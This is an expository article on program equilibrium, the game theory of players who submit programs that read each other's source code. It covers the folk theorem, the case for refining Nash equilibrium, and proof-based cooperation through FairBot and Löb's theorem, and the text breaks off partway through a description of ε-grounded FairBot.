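# Refinements of Nash equilibrium for games in which players submit programs

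## What is a program game, and which outcomes can be equilibria in it?

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that chooses an action for them. Each program can read the other players' source code before it chooses, so a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is of the right kind and otherwise doesn't. Economists and computer scientists have studied these games since the 1980s, largely because they make cooperation possible in one-off situations where ordinary play leaves everyone worse off. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer give interactions between AI agents, institutions that are transparent to each other, and commitments as examples of what the model can describe.

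Nash equilibrium, the usual tool for predicting play in a game, is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. In program games, a very large number of outcomes can occur in a Nash equilibrium. A refinement is a further condition that rules out some equilibria as unreasonable. The set of outcomes a refinement starts from can be described exactly, but this requires some definitions.

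### The base game

A game in normal form has a list of players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff to every player for each combination of actions. The players choose once, at the same time. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, tells it as a story about two programmers who decide whether to open their private disk space to public use: each gains when the other's disk is open, and each would rather keep their own closed. With player 1's payoff written first, let the numbers be these:

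| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this table, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, whatever the other player does.

A best reply is an action that earns a player the most, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which everyone's action is a best reply to everyone else's. Here defecting is the best reply to both cooperation (earning 4 rather than 3) and defection (1 rather than 0), so the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each player 1, although mutual cooperation would give each 3. This is still true if players can use mixed strategies, which assign a probability to each action, and maximise their expected payoff. Defecting is better against either action, so it is better against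 any mixture of them.

### From actions to programs

The program game is built on this base game. Each player submits a program in an agreed language, without knowing which program the other player has picked. A computer runs each program with the text of both programs as input. Each program outputs an action, or a mixed strategy from which the computer draws an action. The players then receive the payoffs that the table above assigns to the two actions. If the players submit programs P1 and P2, player 1's payoff is u1(P1(P1, P2), P2(P1, P2)), where u1 is player 1's payoff function in the base game.

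The program game is itself a normal-form game in which the actions are programs, and each player has far more of them than in the underlying game. A program equilibrium, a term Tennenholtz introduced, is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning that no player gains by submitting a different program while the others keep theirs.

It helps to look at a tiny corner of the program game first. Suppose that only three programs exist. CooperateBot cooperates and DefectBot defects, both without looking at their input. CliqueBot compares the opponent's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects. Running every pair and looking up the results in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives:

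| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| **DefectBot** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Two DefectBots are an equilibrium, since nothing earns more than 1 against DefectBot. Two CliqueBots are an equilibrium as well, with 3 each.

The CliqueBot equilibrium survives when the players may submit any program. If player 1 submits CliqueBot and player 2 submits anything else, CliqueBot finds that the texts differ and defects. Player 2 then earns 1 if its program defects, 0 if it cooperates, and something in between if it randomises, whereas submitting CliqueBot would have earned 3. The argument is short because CliqueBot compares only the programs' text, so what the deviating program does with its input doesn't matter. This also makes the equilibrium fragile, because CliqueBot defects even against a copy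 of itself with one extra space.

The same reasoning applies without computers. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a 2007 working paper by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, describes a divorcing couple whose settlement has the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse may hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everybody else, including a spouse who has no lawyer and intends to cooperate. Both spouses hiring flexible lawyers is an equilibrium for the same reason that both programmers submitting CliqueBot is.

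### Reading code, and stopping

CliqueBot needs access to its own source code. Tennenholtz's programming language has a keyword, MYPROGRAM, that stands for the source code of the program containing it. In an ordinary language, a program can instead reconstruct its own source code using a standard trick called quining.

A program responds to the opponent's *text* rather than the opponent's action, which avoids the circularity that easily arises when players condition on each other's actions. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that both advertise a television at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if both players commit to matching the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both consistent with the commitments, so the outcome is undetermined. If one player commits to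 matching and the other to mismatching, no outcome is consistent. The game theorist Nigel Howard addressed this problem in 1971 with an infinite hierarchy, in which a player at each level chooses a rule for responding to the opponent's rules one level down. Programs make the hierarchy unnecessary because their texts are fixed before any of them runs.

Circularity can still arise when the programs run. If each program begins by simulating the other, the simulations never end and neither program produces an action. Tennenholtz prevents this by using a language without loops, in which every branch of a program must end in an instruction to act. A very bad payoff deters players from submitting programs with faulty syntax. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, instead allows arbitrary programs and reduces a player's payoff with every step of computing time.

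The central idea predates its name. Preston McAfee, in a 1984 technical report, and J. V. Howard (not the Howard of the metagame theory above), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1988), each proposed a program that cooperates with its own copy. According to *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013), the program Howard wrote out was in BASIC and prints "Same Program" when its input is its own text and "Different Program" otherwise. Ariel Rubinstein's 1998 book on bounded rationality discusses the same idea and includes a version of the general theorem that follows.

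### Which payoffs are on offer

CliqueBot makes one good outcome an equilibrium in one game. Two conditions on payoffs determine which outcomes program equilibria can produce in any game.

The first is feasibility. A combination of payoffs is feasible if the players can bring it about by some choice of strategies in the base game. In the narrow version, which Tennenholtz uses, each player randomises independently. In the wide version, which is standard in the theory of repeated games, the players may also coordinate their randomising, for instance by all watching the same coin toss. The feasible payoffs in the wide version are all the weighted averages of the payoff combinations in the table, a set called their convex hull.

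The other condition concerns what a player can be made to accept. Imagine that everyone else gangs up on player 1 and picks the mixed strategies that are worst for player 1, while player 1 replies to them as well as possible. The payoff player 1 ends up with is player 1's minimax payoff:

v1 = min over the others' mixed strategies of (max over player 1's actions of u1).

A combination of payoffs is individually rational if every player gets at least their minimax payoff, which Tennenholtz calls the threat point. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the worst player 2 can do to player 1 is defect. Player 1's best reply is also to defect, so the minimax payoff is 1 for each player.

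With the payoffs above it is easy to compute the whole set. Say player 1 cooperates with probability p and player 2 with probability q. Since cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 3, player 1 expects 1 + 3q − p and player 2 expects 1 + 3p − q. Both numbers are at least 1 exactly when neither player cooperates more than three times as often as the other. That leaves a four-sided region with corners at (1, 1), (3, 3), (1, 3 2/3) and (3 2/3, 1). Mutual cooperation and mutual defection belong to it, and so do some very lopsided deals. (In this particular game the narrow and the wide version of feasibility agree. In most games they don't.)

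### The folk theorem

Tennenholtz's theorem is that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly the feasible and individually rational payoffs of the base game, with feasibility in the narrow sense. It is a folk theorem, a kind of result that game theorists first proved for repeated games. In those games, patient players sustain an agreement by threatening to punish deviations in later rounds. A program game has only one round, but a program can punish a deviation in that round because it can detect the deviating program's text before acting.

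The proof constructs the programs. Take any feasible and individually rational payoffs, and fix mixed strategies that produce them; these are the agreed play. For each player, also fix the strategies with which the others would hold that player to the minimax payoff. Then write a program that does the following:

1. Compare the text of each other player's program with its own text.
2. If some player's text differs, play this program's part in holding that player to the minimax payoff.
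3. If all the texts are the same, play the agreed strategy.

If everyone submits this program, everyone plays the agreed strategy. If one player submits something else, the others punish that player, who then gets at most the minimax payoff. Each player gets at least that much under the agreement, so no one gains by deviating.

In Tennenholtz's construction, all players submit the same program, even when the agreement requires them to do different things. The program lists the agreed strategies and punishments of all the players, and a second keyword, MYINDEX, stands for the number of the player who submitted it, so each player's copy can carry out that player's part. If the players submitted different programs, player 1's would seem to need a copy of player 2's, which would need a copy of player 1's, and so on without end.

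In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players could make a lopsided agreement in which player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates half the time. Player 1 then expects 1.5 and player 2 expects 3.5. If player 1 submits any program other than the agreed one, such as DefectBot or a program that cooperates only half the time, player 2's program defects and player 1 gets at most 1. Player 1 therefore has no profitable deviation, and neither does player 2. The agreement is a program equilibrium, just as mutual cooperation is.

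The converse, that there are no other equilibrium payoffs, has a short proof for two players. Any two programs output a pair of mixed strategies, so the payoffs are feasible. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player has a mixed strategy that guarantees at least the minimax payoff whatever the opponent does. A player whose program earns less than that would therefore gain by switching to a program that ignores its input and plays this strategy.

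The theorem assumes that a program can't predict its opponent's random choices, which matters because some punishments depend on chance. For example, in a game where one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by mismatching, the punisher has to choose at random, and a deviator who knew the choice in advance would escape. In Tennenholtz's model, programs output probabilities and the choice is drawn afterward, so a deviating program can read its opponent's probabilities but not the choice itself.

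### What independent randomising cannot reach

The narrow notion of feasibility has a drawback, which Kalai and colleagues illustrate with a market-entry game. Two firms each choose whether to enter. If only one enters, it earns 10 and the other earns nothing. If both enter, each earns 1, and if both stay out, neither earns anything.

| | Firm 2 in | Firm 2 out |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 in** | 1, 1 | 10, 0 |
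| **Firm 1 out** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Going in is better whatever the other firm does, so without programs both firms go in and earn 1, which is also the minimax payoff. The firms would prefer to toss a coin for the market, which gives each an expected payoff of 5, but programs that randomise separately cannot coordinate on a single toss. If each firm enters with probability p, each expects p² + 10p(1 − p), or 10p − 9p². The best choice is p = 5/9, which gives each firm 25/9, or about 2.78. This is less than 5 because the firms both enter or both stay out a little over half the time, and then neither earns the 10.

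No independent mixtures give both firms more than 2 7/9, but one firm can get more than that if the other gets less. If firm 1 enters with probability 7/9 and firm 2 with probability 1/3, firm 1 expects 5 4/9 and firm 2 expects exactly its minimax payoff of 1, so by the folk theorem this is also a program equilibrium. It is still wasteful, because the two payoffs add up to about 6.4, while a shared coin would give a total of 10.

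Kalai and colleagues close the gap with commitment devices. A device is anything that picks an action for its owner in response to the other player's device, so programs and the lawyers in the divorce are both examples. In the device space they construct, each player submits a description x of the joint play they propose, a number r between 0 and 1, and a fallback action s. If the two descriptions match, the system adds the two numbers, drops the whole-number part, and uses the remainder to draw actions from the proposed joint play. If the descriptions differ, each player plays their fallback action.

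For the two firms, let x be "with probability one half, firm 1 enters alone; with probability one half, firm 2 enters alone", and let firm 1 get the market when the leftover number is below one half. Each firm draws its r uniformly from the interval between 0 and 1 and sets its fallback to "in". A firm gains nothing by choosing its r deliberately, because the other firm's r is uniformly distributed, which makes the leftover part of the sum uniform whatever r the first firm picks. A firm that writes a different x triggers the other firm's fallback, "in", and gets at most 1. Each firm therefore expects 5, and neither can improve on it. Game theorists call such a draw a jointly controlled lottery, since it is fair as long as at least one of the two players is honest.

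The same construction works for any two-player game with finitely many actions. The result is a folk theorem with feasibility in the wide sense, meaning that every individually rational payoff in the convex hull is an equilibrium payoff of the device game. In the entry game, these payoffs form the triangle with corners (1, 1), (1, 9) and (9, 1). The devices are also voluntary. A player can decline to commit and simply choose an action, and the opponent's device cannot react to that action. The published version, *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010), changes the example so that a clash pays 2 each. This raises the best equal payoff from independent mixing to 3 1/8, but independent mixing still cannot reach (5, 5).

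These devices achieve more than Tennenholtz's programs, even though each device outputs a definite action and the programs may output probabilities, because the randomness enters at a different point. Tennenholtz has each player choose one program with certainty, and the programs then randomise independently. Kalai and colleagues let the players randomise over which device to submit. Since the devices respond to each other, both can use the random numbers written into them, so two private draws serve as one public draw.

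This creates a problem, which Kalai and colleagues discuss in the 2010 paper. If the punishment has to be unpredictable and the player draws it before submitting, the opponent's device might read it from the player's device. They prevent this by using a space of devices in which none can respond to the other side's fallback action. A program that tosses its coin when it runs avoids the problem because, as noted earlier, the toss happens after anyone has read the code.

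According to Fortnow, the wide folk theorem carries over to Tennenholtz's programs once players can randomise over which program to submit. A simple example with the two firms adapts a contract that Kalai and colleagues describe for sharing an indivisible item. Each firm tosses a coin to choose between two programs that are identical except for one digit, 1 or 2. Each program checks whether the opponent's text is the same as its own apart from that digit. If it is, firm 1 enters alone when the digits match, and firm 2 enters alone when they don't. If the texts differ anywhere else, the program enters. Each firm gets 5 on average, and neither gains by favouring one digit or by submitting some other program.

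Both versions require the players to write the same thing. If two firms submit different but sensible descriptions of a fair lottery, they play their fallbacks and earn 1 each. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their construction takes substantial coordination to achieve anything beyond minimax play. The 2010 paper suggests that non-binding talk beforehand would usually provide this coordination, much as a buyer and a seller agree on one of the many contracts an estate agent keeps in the office.

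## Why might Nash equilibrium be too weak a test for programs?

There are three complaints about program equilibrium. The first is that it works only if each player knows exactly which program the other will submit. For example, two firms might each submit their half of a good equilibrium but describe the same fair lottery in different words. Their programs are then incompatible, and the firms get the payoffs they would have had without any programs. The second complaint is that even players who do know each other's programs could end up with almost any outcome, so the concept predicts little. The third is that some of the outcomes it allows are wasteful, or depend on threats that would hurt the player who carries them out. A condition that deals with one of these complaints often leaves the others unresolved.

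### Too many outcomes

In the Prisoner's Dilemma without programs, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. With programs, Nash equilibrium allows outcomes as lopsided as player 1 defecting with probability 0.6 while player 2 always cooperates. Player 1's expected payoff is then 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6, and player 2's is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.

Two copies of the matching program from the folk theorem can enforce this deal. Player 2 has good reason to dislike it, but would get only the minimax payoff of 1, instead of 1.2, by switching to DefectBot.

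In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan interviews Oesterheld, a computer scientist who has written several of the papers on the subject. Oesterheld gives a slightly milder example, in which player 1 cooperates 60% of the time and player 2 always cooperates, so player 1 gets 3.4 and player 2 gets 1.8. Player 1 can cooperate even less often than in either example. If player 1 cooperates one third of the time, player 2 gets exactly 1, and below that rate player 2 would rather defect. Oesterheld concludes that "almost everything can happen", except one player always cooperating while the other always defects.

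The feasible payoffs form a parallelogram with corners (1, 1), (4, 0), (3, 3) and (0, 4), and its area is 8. The equilibrium payoffs fill 5⅓ of that, or two thirds. The other third consists of payoffs that give at least one player less than 1, which that player can avoid by submitting DefectBot, a program that doesn't read its input. Nash equilibrium therefore excludes only payoffs that a player could avoid without reading the other program, even though the programs can read each other. Each equilibrium payoff also results from infinitely many pairs of programs. For example, if both players add the same comment to CliqueBot, the result is a new equilibrium with the same payoffs.

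Repeated games have the same problem. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) points out that their "vast multiplicity of equilibria" leaves a player wondering which one to play. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) observes that the existence of cooperative equilibria in the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain how players come to coordinate on them. In repeated games, impatience rules out some equilibria, because players who care less about later rounds can sustain less cooperation. It rules out none in a program game, where the punishment comes in the same round as the deviation.

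It isn't obvious that (3.6, 1.2) is unreasonable, though. It lies on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no feasible payoffs are better for one player without being worse for the other. The threat behind it is also easy to believe, since player 1 would want to defect anyway. Someone who wants to exclude this hard bargain needs an argument about fairness, or about how players arrive at one bargain rather than another.

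### Waste, and threats that cost the threatener

Other equilibria look worse. In the demand game, player 1 chooses Yield or Fight while player 2 chooses Share or Demand.

| | Player 2 shares | Player 2 demands |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 yields** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Player 1 fights** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without programs, player 1 should yield, because yielding gives at least 1 and fighting gives 0. Player 2 should therefore demand, and (1, 3) is the only Nash equilibrium payoff. Player 2 can hold player 1 down to a minimax payoff of 1 by demanding, and player 1 can hold player 2 down to a minimax payoff of 0 by fighting.

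The payoffs (2, 2) can be reached in equilibrium if both players submit the same program, which compares the two submitted texts. If the texts are the same, player 1 yields and player 2 shares. If they differ, player 1 fights and player 2 demands. Neither player gains by submitting a different program, since player 2 would then get 0 and player 1 would get at most 1.

The outcome is pleasant, but it depends on a threat that would also hurt player 1. If player 2 submitted "always Demand", player 1's program would fight and player 1 would get 0, whereas a program that always yields would get 1. The test for Nash equilibrium does not detect this loss because it compares player 1's programs only against the program that player 2 actually submits, and player 1's program never fights that one. Every equilibrium that gives player 2 less than 3 needs a program that would sometimes fight, because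 player 2 could demand and get 3 against a program that always yields.

If the agreed play instead has player 1 fight 40% of the time even when the texts match, while player 2 shares, each player expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Both would get 2 if player 1 never fought, but (1.2, 1.2) is still an equilibrium payoff because 1.2 is above both minimax payoffs.

Player 1 could submit "always Yield" instead. The texts would then differ, player 2's program would demand, and player 1 would get 1. Player 2's program punishes player 1 for refusing to fight, although the fighting accounts for player 2's missing 0.8. Player 2 can't escape either, since any change to player 2's program makes a fight certain. The players would have to change programs together to escape, but Nash equilibrium considers only one player's change at a time.

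The equilibrium payoffs of the demand game form a triangle with corners (1, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3). Only the side from (2, 2) to (1, 3) is free of waste. At (1, 1), player 1 fights half the time.

Waste and costly threats often occur together, but either can occur without the other. The (2, 2) equilibrium has a costly threat and no waste. Two DefectBots in the Prisoner's Dilemma waste 2 each but make no threats.

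### Knowing the other program exactly

In any Nash equilibrium, each player gives a best reply to what the others do, so each must predict the others correctly. This matters more in some games than in others. In the Prisoner's Dilemma without programs, a player who predicts wrongly loses nothing, because defecting is the best reply to everything. With matching programs, which cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, the players must predict each other's program character for character to cooperate.

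Oesterheld gave Filan the example of one player who writes "if the two programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another who writes "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate". These are the same rule, but the programs defect against each other because their texts differ. He grants that players can sometimes agree on a text beforehand, but doubts that this works so well when people write their programs separately, perhaps at different times, and the programs have more to do than play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds, each managed by an AI system with code specific to the fund's own causes. These systems couldn't be copies of each other even if the funds were eager to cooperate.

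Players who fail to coordinate fall back on minimax play, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge of their own construction. In the demand game, this means Fight against Demand. Suppose player 1 submits the matching program for (2, 2) and player 2 submits a matching program for (1, 3). Both programs belong to equilibria, but their texts differ, so both players get 0. Player 1 therefore gets less than the minimax payoff of 1 that an equilibrium would have guaranteed.

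A footnote in their 2007 paper suggests a possible way around the problem. The designers of the devices could build in a default plan, for instance the individually rational one with the highest total payoff, and a player would only have to opt in and supply a random number. Players would no longer have to write identical descriptions, but they would still have to expect each other to opt in, and somebody would have to choose the default. In the demand game, the highest total doesn't settle the choice, because (2, 2) and (1, 3) both add up to 4.

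DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, drop the assumption that players know each other's programs. They say earlier work on program games concentrated on Nash equilibria and did not study failures to coordinate on one. In their example, two players have AI assistants schedule a meeting in one of three slots. Meeting in slot 1 is worth 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, slot 2 reverses these payoffs, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, there is no meeting and both players get 0.

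Player 1 thinks player 2 will probably submit a program that chooses slot 2 against every opponent except "always slot 1", against which it chooses slot 1. This is a sensible expectation, since such a program gets player 2's favourite slot against any opponent that yields and avoids a clash with one that can't. Player 1's best reply is "always slot 1", which would earn 3. Player 2 reasons the same way about player 1 and submits "always slot 2". The meeting doesn't happen, and both get 0.

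Each player here has submitted a program that belongs to a Nash equilibrium. If player 2 had used the program that gives way, neither player could have gained by switching programs. DiGiovanni and colleagues use a weaker concept, subjective equilibrium, in which each player's program is a best reply to what that player believes about the other program, even if the belief is false.

Greater transparency between the programs wouldn't have saved the meeting, because neither person knew the other's program when choosing their own. Duclaux and colleagues call it "a strong descriptive assumption" that programs see each other's exact code, since in practice one might only be able to question a deployed model without seeing inside it, but this concerns the information a program has when it runs.

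### What a refinement is

Game theorists had similar doubts about Nash equilibrium long before anyone applied it to programs. Van Damme's (2002) survey, *Strategic Equilibrium*, starts from the idea of a theory that tells rational players how to play. If everyone knows the theory, nobody should have a reason to depart from its advice. So a theory that recommends one strategy to each player has to recommend a Nash equilibrium, but it doesn't follow that every Nash equilibrium would be good advice.

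Reinhard Selten showed in 1965 that some Nash equilibria involve choices that rational players would not make. Van Damme illustrates this with a small game, which one can read as a newcomer deciding whether to enter a market that has an established shop. If the newcomer stays out, it gets 1 and the shop gets 3. If it enters, the shop can fight, which gives both 0, or accept the competition, which gives the newcomer 3 and the shop 1.

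In one equilibrium, the newcomer enters and the shop accepts this. In another, the shop plans to fight and the newcomer stays out. Staying out is the newcomer's best reply to the plan, and the plan doesn't lower the shop's payoff because the newcomer never enters. But if the newcomer did enter, the shop would get 0 from fighting and 1 from accepting, so it would accept. The newcomer can predict this, and so has no good reason to believe the threat.

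A refinement is a condition added to the definition of Nash equilibrium that turns an objection like this into a general rule. The rule must apply to every game in some class, so that one can check an equilibrium against it without relying on taste. More than one equilibrium may satisfy a refinement. Van Damme treats choosing among them as a further problem, equilibrium selection, for which John Harsanyi and Selten proposed a general theory in 1988. Van Damme also finds that reasonable requirements on an equilibrium can easily conflict.

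Oesterheld told Filan that papers on program games typically prove that certain programs form a Nash equilibrium, then argue less formally that these programs are better than CliqueBot because they don't depend on where the opponent's code has spaces. When he and his co-authors presented one such paper at a conference, a game theorist found it strange that they hadn't built this kind of robustness into a solution concept. Oesterheld said the details are hard to pin down. For example, it is unclear how severely a program should respond to an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time instead of always.

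Selten's argument also doesn't carry over directly to programs. As van Damme puts it, the threat to fight is empty because the player who makes it can't commit to it. But submitting a program is a commitment, so in the demand game a program that fights deviators will do so even if player 1 no longer wants it to. Anyone who wants to exclude the (2, 2) equilibrium because carrying out its threat would hurt player 1 has to find another point at which player 1 could reconsider, or another reason player 1 wouldn't write such a program.

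### The case for a permissive concept

One can also defend the large set of equilibria. A folk theorem is a result about what commitment makes possible, so it should cover all the possibilities. One cooperative equilibrium is enough to show that two strangers can cooperate in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, even if bad equilibria also exist. Kalai and colleagues take this view in their 2010 paper. Their stated goal is "to map out the mathematical possibilities of commitment devices", and they leave it to later work, which may involve psychology, to determine which devices are natural. Choosing among the possibilities is then a separate question, as it is in ordinary games.

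This is a good answer to the complaint about the number of outcomes. It even makes (1.2, 1.2) useful as a warning about where transparent players could get stuck. It is less helpful to a player choosing a program, because all that follows from the matching construction is that the player should submit the same program as the other player. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that program equilibrium requires the programs' designers to be rational and does not address how the programs themselves should reason. A refinement therefore has to rest on some claim about the designers, such as what they know about each other, whether they can talk, or whether they can replace a program after submitting it.

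For any proposed refinement, one can ask which equilibria it removes, which it keeps, and what it assumes about the player who writes the program. For example, the simple requirement that payoffs lie on the Pareto frontier removes (1.2, 1.2) in the demand game and the pair of DefectBots in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It keeps (3.6, 1.2), and it keeps (2, 2) along with the threat to fight. It also assumes that players have some way to change their programs together, since neither can escape a wasteful equilibrium by acting alone.

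## Should a program cooperate with cooperators that are written differently?

Suppose two programmers both choose CliqueBot, and one adds a comment to the code. The two versions then defect against each other because their texts differ, although each forms an equilibrium with its own copy.

| | CliqueBot | CliqueBot with a comment |
|---|---|---|
| **CliqueBot** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **CliqueBot with a comment** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

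Both programmers wanted to cooperate and chose the same rule, but they earn no more than two DefectBots would. If a share s of possible opponents use the player's own version and the rest use other versions, CliqueBot earns 3s + (1 − s) = 1 + 2s on average. With ten equally common versions, the average is 1.2.

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, notes that C++ and Python versions of the program would also defect against each other. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of such programs to an all-out war between cliques. They consider giving the program a list of acceptable texts. The designer would have to restrict the list to programs that cooperate back, and it wouldn't help with programs the designer hadn't thought of. A designer also can't make the program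 compare behaviour perfectly instead of comparing texts, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they always act alike.

### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

A program could instead run its opponent and copy the result, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. Barasz and colleagues study FairBot, a program that cooperates if there is a mathematical proof that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects.

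A proof in this sense is a text in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it. FairBot uses the axioms of Peano arithmetic, a standard theory of the whole numbers. These axioms are enough for reasoning about programs because numbers can encode a program and every step of its run. CooperateBot's code contains only the instruction to cooperate, so there is a short proof that it cooperates with FairBot, and FairBot therefore cooperates with it. There is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot defects against it.

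All this assumes that the axioms are sound, meaning that everything they prove is true. If they are, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, because it cooperates only if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates. Barasz and colleagues call such a program unexploitable. A player facing FairBot in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore can't earn the 4 from defecting against a cooperator, and can earn at most the 3 from mutual cooperation. So if two FairBots cooperate with each other, they are a program equilibrium.

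Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first showed in an unpublished draft. This isn't obvious, because each FairBot cooperates only if there is a proof that the other one cooperates. Both mutual cooperation and mutual defection seem to fit this rule, and neither program has an instruction to go first. Critch and the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked all got the answer wrong at first.

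### Löb's theorem

The proof uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let P be any statement that the axioms can express. If the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then they also prove P.

By Löb's theorem, a sound system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only for the statements P that it proves anyway. This is surprising because it seems that a sound system should be able to prove this for every P. For example, if P is "0 = 1", then "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to a claim that the system is consistent. If the system proved this claim, it would also prove 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

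Löb's theorem has a short proof that uses a self-referential sentence. A standard construction gives a sentence S equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Assume the axioms prove "if P is provable, then P".

1. If S is provable, then it is also provable that S is provable, because checking a proof is a finite calculation.
2. S and "S is provable" together imply P. So if S is provable, P is provable.
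3. By the assumption, if P is provable, then P. So if S is provable, then P.
4. The conclusion of step 3 is equivalent to S, and the axioms are strong enough to carry out steps 1 to 3. So the axioms prove S.
5. Since S is provable, P follows by step 3.

Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". By the definition of FairBot, P holds exactly when P is provable. This follows directly from the code, so the axioms prove it, and in particular they prove "if P is provable, then P". By Löb's theorem, they therefore prove P, so both FairBots cooperate. Mutual defection seemed possible but is not, because it requires that P have no proof.

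Two FairBots can cooperate even if their text, layout or programming language differs. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and let B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". If A is provable, FairBot 2 cooperates, so B holds. Likewise, if B is provable, A holds. So if "A and B" is provable, both hold. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate.

Barasz and colleagues show that the two programs can even use different axioms, as long as these share a common core strong enough for the argument. Two FairBots would still cooperate if one added the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent and the other added the assumption that it is inconsistent. But the second FairBot would no longer be unexploitable. It would cooperate with a program that cooperates only if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, because its axioms imply that this program will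 cooperate, when in fact the program defects.

### Searches that end

FairBot as defined so far can't be run, because no algorithm can determine for every statement whether it has a proof. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) uses a version that always stops, called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". DupocBot goes through all texts of up to k characters in alphabetical order. It cooperates if one of them proves that the opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects.

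The limit k on proof length can change the outcome. Critch and colleagues illustrate this with CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. If k is 10 characters, CupodBot cooperates with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. If k is a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, CupodBot finds a proof and defects. DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates, defects even against CooperateBot when k is too small.

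Löb's theorem in its usual form is about proofs of any length, so it doesn't directly apply to DupocBot. Critch proved a version for bounded proofs. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a limit on proof length that grows fast enough with k. If the axioms prove, for all k, that p(k) holds whenever it has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then they prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. Roughly, this works because a proof that mentions k needs only about as many extra symbols as k has digits, so for large k the limit exceeds the length of the proof. So two DupocBots with a large enough k cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked this result in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify.

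Critch also gives a general condition under which programs cooperate with each other. Let G be a function that grows with the length of the opponent's code. A program A with limit k is G-fair if it can be proved that A cooperates whenever there is a proof of at most k + G(length of the opponent's code) characters that the opponent cooperates with A. The G term allows longer proofs when the opponent's code is longer. Critch proves that if G grows fast enough, any two G-fair programs cooperate with each other once both their limits are large enough. The limits don't have to be equal, and the programs may do anything against opponents for which there is no such proof.

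CliqueBot isn't G-fair, because it defects against programs that provably cooperate with it but have different source code. CooperateBot is G-fair, because it always cooperates. So a G-fair program rewards cooperation but may not protect itself against defectors. DupocBot does both, because it cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate.

Some programs that look cooperative do not cooperate with each other. CupodBot never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it, so it seems even friendlier than DupocBot. Critch and colleagues left open what happens when the two meet with the same k, and Duclaux and colleagues showed that DupocBot defects and earns 4, while CupodBot cooperates and earns 0. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot turns it into CupodBot, and in the proof system of Duclaux and colleagues, the same swap turns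 every proof into another proof of equal length. The two programs therefore make opposite moves when they meet, and since DupocBot is unexploitable, it is the one that defects. By the same symmetry, two CupodBots with a large k defect against each other.

### Running the opponent and copying it

Proofs are useful only if the opponent's code is something one can prove things about. Cooper and colleagues point out that this may be difficult or impossible if the opponent is, for example, a large neural network. One can still run such a program. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, found a simple way to stop mutual simulation from going on forever. His program, the ε-grounded FairBot, does the following:

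1. With a small probability ε, cooperate, whatever the opponent's program is.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program with this program's text as its input, and copy the result.

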